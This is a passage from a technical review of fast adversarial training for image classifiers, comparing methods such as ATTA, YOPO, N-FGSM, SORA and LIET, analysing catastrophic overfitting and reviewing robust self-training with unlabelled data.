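With one attack step per epoch, ATTA trained the WRN-34-10 in 134 minutes, 15 times faster than PGD-10. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was higher, at 50.96% against 47.07%, but its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower. Much of the speed-up came from the shorter schedule. ATTA with ten steps runs as many attack steps per update as PGD-10, but it took only 690 minutes because it trained for 40 epochs. Going from ten steps to one made training another 5.1 times faster. The short run may also have ended before robust overfitting set in, which would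 explain part of the gain in robustness. A 40-epoch run of PGD-10 would have shown whether it did.

*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) points out that ATTA also uses a lot of memory. Storing one perturbation for every CIFAR-10 training image takes about 0.6 GB at four bytes per value. For ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, it would take about 770 GB. On Tiny ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI, a later method that also stores past perturbations, compared with 4.6 GB for FGSM-RS.

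The idea has also been used outside image classifiers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) keeps one set of perturbations across all batches and updates them three times per batch. It uses fresh perturbations for evaluation because the reused set might get stuck at a poor local maximum during training.

### Restricting the attack to the first layer

The pixels affect the loss only through the network's first layer. By the chain rule, the pixel gradient is the gradient at that layer's output multiplied by the layer's own gradient. Computing the first factor requires a pass through the whole network, while the rest takes little computation.

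*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces YOPO, which computes the most computationally demanding part of the attack gradient once and reuses it for n small steps before recomputing it. Over m rounds, YOPO updates the perturbation m × n times using about m full passes, each of which also provides gradients for the weight update. With n = 1, the method is nearly the same as Free training, but it updates the weights only at the end of each batch.

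Holding the gradient from above the first layer fixed assumes that everything above that layer responds linearly to the perturbation. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is also linear, the gradient doesn't change during the n steps, so they add up to one longer step.

In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, YOPO with m = 5 and n = 3 trained in 335 minutes and reached 48.24% accuracy under a PGD-20 attack. This was slightly higher than with PGD-10 training, though clean accuracy was one point lower. YOPO was 6 times faster than PGD-10 training. Using five passes instead of 11 accounts for a speed-up of only 2.2 times, so a shorter schedule probably supplied much of the rest.

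### Fewer images or fewer steps

Training on half the images halves the number of passes per epoch, but choosing which half takes computation, typically a forward pass per image to find its current loss. Dropping images that the model already classifies robustly may reduce robustness, since GAIRAT gave such images almost no weight and scored below PGD-AT under AutoAttack. Dropping images permanently also shrinks the training set, which is likely to worsen robust overfitting.

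Keeping every image and attacking only some of them seems safer. Attacking half of each batch with PGD-10 takes an average of six pairs of passes per image instead of 11. In the MART experiments, leaving 13% of the training images unattacked did little harm when the model already classified those images correctly, but half may be too many.

Another option is to start with few attack steps and add more later, because a short attack is enough to fool the model early in training. Cai and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it curriculum adversarial training. Using three steps for the first half of the epochs and ten for the second takes 7.5 pairs per update on average, 32% fewer than PGD-10 throughout. Using few steps for the whole run lowers robust accuracy. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, it was 47.07% with ten steps, 43.55% with five and 41.38% with three. A schedule that ends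 with ten steps should lose less accuracy than using few steps throughout. FAT also saves attack steps, but it varies the number for each image.

### When one step is enough

Close to an image x, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

where g is the pixel gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The single FGSM step is the best possible attack when the last term is negligible everywhere within the budget, since the gradient is then the same at every point.

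Larger budgets break this condition because the linear term grows in proportion to the perturbation's size, while the curvature term grows with its square. Suppose a step of size t, in units of 1/255, raises the loss by t − t²/20. The rise peaks at 5 when t is 10. With a budget of 8, a full step raises the loss by 4.8, the most possible within that budget. With a budget of 16, a full step overshoots the peak and raises the loss by only 3.2, so the model trains on an easier image than a multi-step attack would find.

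In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measure the departure from linearity by comparing the direction of the pixel gradient before and after the attack step. They show that, for small steps, the misalignment between the two directions grows with the square of the step size.

Results at larger budgets fit this account. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that at a budget of 16/255, FGSM-RS reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

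Andriushchenko and Flammarion also use linearity to explain why the random start helps. They argue that it shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With a step of 1.25ε, the perturbation is about 89% as long as in plain FGSM. Wong and colleagues had suggested that training examples need to cover the whole allowed region, including changes smaller than ε, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this variety is not crucial. A result in the 2023 LAW paper supports their explanation, since plain FGSM training with no random start also avoided collapse when the step was only 4/255. But a shorter step also weakens the attack, so it can't simply replace PGD at a large budget.

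The linearity of the loss also depends on the weights, which change during training. Teymourian and colleagues observed a nearly linear loss early in FGSM training, when accuracy under FGSM and PGD was about the same. A few updates before robustness collapsed, the loss began to curve between the clean image and the FGSM example. The loss can therefore stay nearly linear for many epochs and stop being so within a single epoch, which is how catastrophic overfitting begins.

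## Preventing the sudden collapse of single-step training

After catastrophic overfitting, a model still resists the one-step attack it trained on but fails against almost any stronger attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a typical case, in which a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 20, accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM held up and clean accuracy rose.

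Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights more often, and found that the collapse took about 75 weight updates, or a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 updates apart, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also fell from 0.82 to zero. Once the FGSM step no longer raises the loss, the model is in effect training on unattacked images, which explains the better clean accuracy.

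Images near the decision boundary lose robustness first. About 16% of the images that were robust at the start of the collapse lost their robustness at least 100 updates before the median image. For these images, the true-class logit had exceeded the highest wrong-class logit by a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. A second, independently trained model lost robustness on the same images in a similar order.

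### How to detect it

Training loss and FGSM accuracy don't reveal the collapse, since both depend on the attack that has stopped working. The most practical check, already recommended for early stopping, is to attack about 1,000 held-out images with PGD-10 after every epoch. This adds about a tenth to the computation of single-step training. Pan counts a run as collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a poor warning on its own, because healthy runs can have gaps of 15 points.

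PGD-3 is too weak for this check. In Pan's run, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the model. This is gradient masking, in which the loss near the image is so flat or distorted that the first few steps make little progress and only a longer attack gets past that region. Three steps of 2/255 also can't move a pixel value more than 6/255 from its starting point, so PGD-3 covers less of the perturbation budget.

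An earlier warning comes from the gradient comparison that Teymourian and colleagues use to measure curvature, which they call PertAlign:

PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(x + η), ∇ₓL(x + η + δ) )

Here η is the random start and δ is the step. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack. The second comes from continuing the backward pass that updates the weights one layer further, to the pixels, so the measure adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, the measure began to drop at update 3,775, while FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated only around update 3,825. Fifty updates pass in seconds, so this warning is useful only if the training code responds to it automatically. Pan found that the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions gave a longer warning of 200 to 300 updates, but measuring it requires running PGD.

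If a finished model is robust, its accuracy against FGSM should fall steadily as the attack budget grows. Teymourian and colleagues found that the accuracy of a collapsed model trained at 8/255 dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The model has learned to resist changes of particular sizes, and a smaller change can fool it.

Finally, the chosen checkpoint should be tested with AutoAttack, because even PGD-10 can miss a collapse. One of Pan's runs scored 59.2% under PGD-10 on validation images, but on the test set it scored 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the model had memorised the validation distribution, but it seems more likely that PGD-10 was too weak, since the test images come from the same distribution and the figures use different attacks. The model's clean accuracy of 92.6% was also suspicious, being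 12 points higher than a healthy run's.

### GradAlign: penalising a gradient that turns

If FGSM fails because the loss curves within the budget, the most direct remedy is to penalise the curvature. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds this term to the FGSM loss:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is random noise drawn uniformly from within the budget. The term is zero if the gradient points the same way at the clean image and at the noisy one, and λ if the two gradients are at right angles. It resembles PertAlign, but GradAlign trains the model to keep the value high instead of only monitoring it.

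GradAlign is slow because its regularization term contains gradients, so minimizing it requires differentiating through a gradient computation. In tests by Pan and Yao, GradAlign took 80% as long as weight-averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it was slower than the multi-step method it was meant to replace, taking 35,944 seconds compared with 28,573.

### N-FGSM and FGSM-PGI: changing where the attack starts

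Unlike FGSM-RS, N-FGSM draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget ε, usually up to 2ε. It then takes one FGSM step and does not clip the result. With a budget of 8, a pixel change that starts at 12 and has a positive gradient ends at 20, where FGSM-RS would have clipped it to 8. The perturbations vary widely in size, which makes it hard for the model to become robust to perturbations of only one size. The extra noise requires almost no computation, and N-FGSM trains about as fast as FGSM-RS.

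FGSM-PGI starts from experience instead of noise. It builds each starting perturbation from those of earlier training, so a single step continues an attack that is already fairly strong. It also penalises the squared distance between the predictions at the starting point and at the finished adversarial example:

β · ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x + δ₀) ‖²

Storing the perturbations takes up the memory noted earlier, and a good starting perturbation does not guarantee stable training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested FGSM-MEP, a related method that accumulates perturbations over epochs with momentum. At a budget of 16/255, it collapsed in all three CIFAR-10 runs and finished with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

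### NuAT, AAER and LIET: changing what the model learns from the attack

NuAT puts the differences between clean and attacked logits for a whole batch in a matrix, with one row per image, and adds the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to the loss. This norm depends on both the size of the differences and how much their directions vary. For example, if an attack shifts the logits of two images by a distance of 1 each, the norm is 1.41 when both shifts point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles.

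AAER (abnormal adversarial examples regularisation) targets attacked images that have a lower loss than their clean versions, which happens when an FGSM step overshoots far enough. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links these abnormal examples to the onset of the collapse. Before the collapse, the decision boundary is only slightly distorted. Training on the abnormal examples distorts it further, which produces more of them in the next batch. AAER breaks this loop with a penalty based on how many abnormal examples a batch contains and how the attack changes the model's outputs on them.

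LIET (2025) removes label information. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. A model that learns to infer the label from the perturbation can lower its training loss without becoming more robust.

### SORA: choosing the step size from the curvature

An FGSM step that overshoots the peak is too long, and SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how long it should be. Let g be the pixel gradient before a step of size α, g′ the gradient after it, and p the sign of g. The ratio

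r = (p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

is the slope of the loss after the step as a share of the slope before it. If the loss is quadratic along the step, the slope falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − r)

For the earlier curve, in which a step of size t raises the loss by t − t²/20, the slope after a step of 2 is 0.8 times the original slope. The formula puts the peak at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, which is correct.

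Computing α* for the current batch before attacking it would require an extra pass, so SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches. It also replaces the α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, which makes training more stable but turns the formula into a heuristic. It caps α* at twice the budget, then draws a separate step size between zero and α* for every pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, α* stays at its cap until the average r falls below about 0.68.

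On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at the same value for nearly the whole run, so the curvature estimate had little effect. SORA's advantage appeared on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, where the step size changed continually. SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.90% and AAER 1.89%. Replacing the adaptive step with a fixed one cut SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. SORA's lead was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It scored 18.56% against 17.18% for AAER, and its clean accuracy was nine points higher.

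Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's hyperparameters the same across all datasets, using the best published configuration for the competing methods. This favours methods that transfer well without retuning. They searched for better settings for some of the competing methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss of performance on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

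### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan lets the collapse begin and then undoes it. During the collapse of plain FGSM training, the running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the current weights lost most of theirs. The method therefore uses the average as a backup:

1. Keep the usual running average of the weights.
2. After each epoch, measure the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images.
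3. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, replace the current weights with the average.
4. Wait at least three epochs before resetting again, and stop after five resets.

The threshold is 8 points because accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best in 600 epochs of healthy training, but was at least 9.6 points below in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse. A reset that comes even one epoch late can fail to save the model. On one run, a threshold of 8 led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the model finished with 7.94%.

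Resetting works only if the average stays robust for long enough, so it doesn't work for every single-step method. With plain FGSM, the result was 38.34%. Pan therefore combined resetting with a loss that keeps the average stable: cross-entropy on the clean image, NuAT's nuclear norm, and a squared distance between the clean and attacked logits of each image. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. Pan calculates that seeing no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

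### Three explanations of the collapse

The local-linearity account from the previous section explains why the training attack stops working and why the gradient's direction changes before accuracy does. It doesn't by itself explain why the loss becomes curved. Lin's feedback loop partly explains this, since a slight distortion produces abnormal examples that make the distortion worse.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model has learned to associate a hidden pattern (the "trigger") with an answer. In their account, FGSM perturbations become weak triggers that identify the true class, and the model responds to them through a separate pathway. This explains more naturally than curvature alone why accuracy on FGSM images can exceed clean accuracy. After one collapse on CIFAR-100 at 16/255, their model classified 47.41% of FGSM images correctly but only 39.40%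 of clean ones.

To test for triggers, they added a term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. The term prevented the collapse in both methods, both networks and both datasets they tried. But it also makes perturbations more varied, which should help under the epsilon-overfitting account too. They also found that the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely in the collapsed model. Any class-specific trigger must therefore be a small part of the perturbations, which fits the trigger account poorly.

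Zhao and colleagues' better evidence comes from the weights of collapsed models, a few of which were far larger than the average for their layer. Penalising such outliers kept FGSM-RS stable at 16/255 in all three runs. They then tried the same penalty when training on images poisoned with a faint pattern for each class, so that a network learns the patterns instead of the objects. With patterns of up to 6/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 10.05% to 86.48%, but at 8/255 accuracy reached only 46.57%. This supports the idea that the two problems share some cause, at least when the patterns are weak.

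The weight-drift account addresses why training doesn't restore the lost robustness. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from the robust average to the collapsed model, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its original value. Because the training loss is nearly flat between the two models, with no barrier separating them, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

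Part of this result restates the problem, because a collapsed model by definition still does well on the training attack. The experiment also shows that the whole path is nearly flat, but not what makes the weights move. Pan suggests random drift from gradient noise, but the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 in all three plain FGSM runs, which looks more like a systematic push. Pan accepts that plain FGSM has such a push and assumes that the new loss removes it.

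The claim that averaging cancels the drift is also doubtful. If the weights drift at random, their running average follows them with a delay. The average would stay in place only if the weights fluctuated around a fixed point, in which case they would not drift away. The results look more like a delay than a cancellation. On CIFAR-10, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights in four of 11 runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed 1 to 29 epochs after the weights in all nine runs that Pan could reconstruct. A reset can still work under these conditions if it comes early.

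The backdoor and weight-drift accounts differ on where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights form most of the harmful pathway. When Pan restored the most heavily changed parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This suggests that the damage is widespread, but it isn't decisive because the runs used different budgets and restoring whole blocks of weights differs from removing individual outliers.

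For someone training a model, local linearity is the most useful of the three explanations because it provides a measure that changes before the model loses robustness.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented more than 20 methods in a single codebase, the FastAT Benchmark, to compare fast methods under equal conditions. Every method uses the same network on a given dataset, trains for 100 epochs on the original images only, and is run three times. Training and evaluation both use a perturbation limit of 8/255, including on Tiny ImageNet.

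| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, time | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 s | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 s | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 s | 26.20% | 18.74% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 s | 25.37% | 17.87% |
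| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| AAER with N-FGSM noise | 47.38% | 1,864 s | 22.74% | 8.74% |

(FGSM-RS-CS adds a constraint to FGSM-RS that makes training converge more smoothly.)

NuAT is the most robust fast method on CIFAR-10 and one of the worst on CIFAR-100. The number of classes may explain this. A matrix of logit differences has at most ten non-zero singular values with ten classes and up to 100 with 100 classes. For changes of the same overall size, the largest possible nuclear norm is therefore √10, or about 3.2, times as high on CIFAR-100, so a weight tuned on CIFAR-10 can be far too strong. Pan's experiments with the same term fit this explanation. A weight of 4.0 worked on CIFAR-10 but gave only 11.20% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, where the best weight was 1.25, which is also 4.0 divided by 3.2. The close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that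 NuAT needs retuning for each dataset.

Some methods also vary widely between runs, which their averages don't show. AAER's score on Tiny ImageNet has a standard deviation of 11.65 points, larger than the score itself. ELLE, which penalises non-linearity in the loss, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those numbers. ELLE averaged 47.19% under PGD-50, so the failure looked much milder even under a 50-step attack.

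Weight averaging and checkpoint selection can also conceal a collapse. Plain FGSM reaches 37.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, although its unaveraged weights have almost no robustness by the end of training. The model with this score is still of limited use because its clean accuracy is only 69.17%.

### Do fast methods match multi-step training?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD-AT with much less computation. The fair comparison is to PGD-AT with weight averaging, because the fast methods use averaging too. They come close to that baseline but don't clearly beat it. On CIFAR-10, NuAT trails by 0.39 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs, and LIET trails by 0.50. On CIFAR-100, LIET trails by 0.26 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it leads by 0.11 points, which is within the variation between runs.

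LIET takes 37% as long as averaged PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, which may justify losing half a point of robustness. But its clean accuracy is also lower, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 7.2 on CIFAR-100, where it reaches 50.47% against 57.62% for averaged PGD-AT. FGSM-PGI balances clean accuracy and robustness better on CIFAR-100, with 56.61% clean accuracy and only 0.35 points less robustness than LIET.

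These results also come from small networks at one perturbation budget. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues found that FGSM-RS and GradAlign both collapsed in all three runs. NuAT stayed stable and finished with 18.06% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Pan's weight-drift method comes closer to matching multi-step training. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, level with averaged PGD-AT, and trains in 1.05 hours instead of about two. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 27.15%, a quarter of a point above the multi-step reference and half a point above LIET. On Tiny ImageNet it reaches 20.47%, 0.70 points above the reference and 0.59 above LIET.

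No run on the last two datasets triggered a reset, so the gains there come from the new loss and its tuning. On CIFAR-100, an earlier choice of weights for the two penalties gave 26.10%, below LIET. Pan raised this to 27.15% by trying other weights and comparing their AutoAttack accuracy, which the protocol measures on the test set. Some of the half-point lead over LIET may therefore come from choosing weights that happened to suit the test images.

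Chao Pan wrote the weight-drift study alone and is lead author on both the benchmark and LIET. The study takes its baseline scores from the benchmark without retraining the models. Using a fixed protocol is better than choosing one that favours the new method, and the code is public. Still, an independent replication would be stronger evidence than further runs by Pan, especially for differences of half a point.

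### Choosing a method by training budget

When there is enough compute for multi-step training, weight-averaged PGD-AT is the safer choice on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It has the best clean accuracy of the leading methods in the benchmark and avoids the usual risk of sudden collapse. TRADES is also worth considering in this case because it outperformed PGD-AT in the earlier CIFAR comparisons.

LIET and FGSM-PGI are the best-supported options that take about 40% of the time of multi-step training. FGSM-PGI suits applications that need clean accuracy, if there is enough memory to store its perturbations. LIET needs much less memory than FGSM-PGI on larger datasets. The weight-drift method takes a little over half the multi-step time and is promising for someone willing to tune two penalty weights on validation images.

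When only a quarter of the time is available, FGSM-RS-CS gives the best results on both CIFAR datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM is about as robust and trains faster. N-FGSM is the easiest to add to existing code because it changes only the noise and the clipping. GradAlign is hard to justify at any of these time limits because it takes nearly as long as multi-step training, or longer.

On an unfamiliar dataset, especially one with fine textures like PathMNIST, SORA is the first fast method to try. Its settings transferred across six datasets, but the benchmark doesn't include it, so it hasn't been compared with LIET or FGSM-PGI under the same protocol. If a short trial collapses under PGD-10, using the remaining compute budget for fewer epochs of multi-step training is likely to take less compute than a long search for settings that keep a single-step method stable.

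## Adding unlabelled images

Neither the fast methods in the last section nor the multi-step training they approximate exceeded 51% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A 2019 model from Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues' *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reached 59.53%. It used plain TRADES and a larger network, but its main advantage was 500,000 extra unlabelled images. They built it to test a theoretical idea about how many examples robust learning needs.

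### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, worked out the number of examples for a problem simple enough to solve on paper. It has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers:

x = y · μ + noise

Here μ is a fixed vector of length √d, and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ in each entry. For example, if every entry of μ is 1, each entry of x averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The learner estimates μ by averaging y · x over the training examples, then classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with this estimate.

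When σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough to reach 1% clean error. To reach 1% robust error, the same method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / ln d examples, any learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to the error of random guessing.

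With d = 10,000, σ = 10, ε = 0.25 and every entry of μ equal to 1, a learner that has seen one example uses that example as its estimate, so each weight is 1 plus noise of about 10. On a new input, the dot product favours the true class by an average margin of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about the same size, so it has the wrong sign 16% of the time. An attacker can shift each input value by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. Because the weights have an average size of 8, the attack moves the dot product by 0.25 × 8 × 10,000 = 20,000, twice the average margin.

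With 25 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks from 10 to 2 and the average weight to 1.8. The attack now moves the dot product by only 4,500. The approximate error rates are:

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 25 | below 0.001% | 0.7% |

Noise in the weights mostly cancels out on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of it at once. Carmon and colleagues give a version of the formula with explicit constants, 4ε²√d, which also comes to 25 examples here. With a million dimensions it comes to 250 examples, while one example still gives the same clean error.

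The lower bound is much weaker in practice. With the constants that Carmon and colleagues derive, it stays below one example at this ε until d reaches nearly four million. The theory therefore explains why the need for data grows, but it doesn't give the number of extra images CIFAR-10 needs.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues found that when every value is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need far more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes small perturbations. They suggest this is why robustness is fairly easy on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. On CIFAR-10, their PGD-trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but had only 47% robust accuracy on the test set.

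### Why the extra examples need no labels

In the worked example, a learner with one labelled example already classifies 84% of clean inputs correctly, so it can label more inputs itself. Each wrong pseudo-label adds −μ to the average instead of μ. With 16% of them wrong, the signal shrinks to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of its full size, while the noise averages out as before. The learner therefore needs 1/0.68² ≈ 2.2 times as many examples, so about 54 unlabelled inputs can replace the 25 labelled ones.

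Carmon and colleagues proved that this works in general, although their bound requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the formula for labelled examples. The bound is loose partly because it allows for a starting classifier that is wrong a third of the time. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently proved that one label and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to ε²√d are enough.

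Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar result without pseudo-labels. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is roughly the line through μ and −μ, and uses one labelled example to decide which end belongs to which class. Their proof requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to d instead of √d.

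Zhai and colleagues also proved a bound that isn't limited to Gaussian data. With high probability, for a model f trained on n labelled examples,

robust error ≤ P(an allowed change alters f's prediction) + clean training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

where R measures how flexible the family of models is and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Only the first term involves an attack, and measuring it takes no labels. The remaining terms are a standard bound on clean error.

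Unlike the exact split behind TRADES, this bound also counts changed predictions on images that the model already gets wrong. That makes the bound looser, but unlabelled images can then help reduce the first term. In the 2017 PGD-AT network, changed predictions accounted for about three quarters of the robust error under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. However, the bound doesn't show how many unlabelled images are needed, and it assumes that they resemble the test images.

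### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the pseudo-labelling argument into a training method for neural networks. Their extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures that its creators gathered by entering keywords into search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. The method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images. Theirs had 96.0% clean accuracy.
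2. Train another classifier to find relevant images. It has eleven classes, the ten in CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. The examples for the extra class were a million random Tiny Images with keywords that don't occur in CIFAR-10.
3. Discard every image that is nearly identical to a CIFAR-10 test image. From the rest, take the 50,000 images per class that the selection classifier is most confident about.
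4. Label these 500,000 images with the classifier from step 1.
5. Train a new network on both sets with TRADES. Every batch contains 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images, so each labelled image counts ten times as much.

Step 1 uses ordinary training because its classifier only labels clean images, and robust training would make it less accurate on them. The last step ran for 39,000 updates, which used each labelled image about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled image about ten times.

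The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under 40-step PGD with five restarts, which Carmon and colleagues tuned to do as much damage as possible to the self-trained model:

| Training | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published WRN-34-10 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, WRN-28-10 with early stopping | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| Robust self-training, WRN-28-10 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, WRN-28-10 | 96.4% | 0% |

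On the same network, the extra images added 8.4 points of robust accuracy and 5.2 points of clean accuracy. Few changes to the loss improve both. The last row shows that the images help only with robust training.

The gain also appears in provable accuracy, so it isn't an artefact of weak attacks. Carmon and colleagues trained networks for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This method can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. At a budget of 2/255, the extra images raised provable accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

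An experiment on SVHN measured how much the benefit of extra images depends on having their true labels. SVHN has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. At a budget of 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy under PGD. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels raised it to 86.4%. The test was an easy one for pseudo-labels, because only 1.6% of them were wrong.

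Adding more unlabelled images brings diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000. With 40,000, the model did worse than the published TRADES model, probably because Carmon and colleagues kept the training settings they had chosen for 500,000.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues tried two ways of using unlabelled images. One is a smoothness loss, which they call "online targets":

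KL(clean prediction, held fixed ‖ attacked prediction)

This is the TRADES penalty, except that the gradient flows only through the prediction for the attacked image. The target is the model's current prediction for the clean image, so it changes during training. The alternative, "fixed targets", labels the images once with an ordinary classifier and then applies PGD-AT to them. It differs from robust self-training mainly in using the PGD-AT loss instead of the TRADES loss. UAT++ adds the changing-target and fixed-target losses together.

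Fixed targets did clearly better than the smoothness loss on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, and about equally well on SVHN. Carmon and colleagues found a similar difference with the same 500,000 unlabelled images. Accuracy under their PGD attack was 62.5% with pseudo-labels, but 56.5% when they applied only a smoothness penalty to those images. A likely reason is that a robust model misclassifies over 10% of clean images, and a smoothness loss, like the TRADES penalty, doesn't correct those mistakes. Pseudo-labels can correct some of them because they come from an ordinary classifier, which is more accurate.

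A model can also bring a smoothness loss to zero without learning to classify, by giving every class the same probability on every image. Uesato and colleagues saw their models learn to do this on unlabelled images when they didn't hold the target fixed. Carmon and colleagues didn't hold it fixed either but didn't see this happen, so the risk seems to depend on other settings.

To measure what labels are worth, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 32,000 training images without theirs. For SVHN, they kept 1,000 labels and added 60,000 unlabelled images. Robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was:

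| Dataset | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images (UAT++) | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, budget 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

The paper reports a CIFAR-10 gain of 21.7 points (21.6 from the rounded figures) and says this is over 95% of the improvement from labelled data. The table's figures give 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. Elsewhere the paper gives 97.6% and 97.9%, almost exactly the ratios 54.1/55.5 and 84.4/86.2. Those percentages would then be shares of the final accuracy, including the part that the labelled images had already supplied. The conclusion that most of the benefit comes without labels still holds.

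The other main result, a 4% improvement on the best earlier CIFAR-10 model, needs more qualification. Uesato and colleagues used all the CIFAR-10 labels and added Tiny Images. They tested the models with the 20-step attack and with MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that tries to make the model assign each image to every wrong class in turn. MultiTargeted used 200 steps and 20 restarts per class.

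| Training | Network | Clean | 20 steps | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
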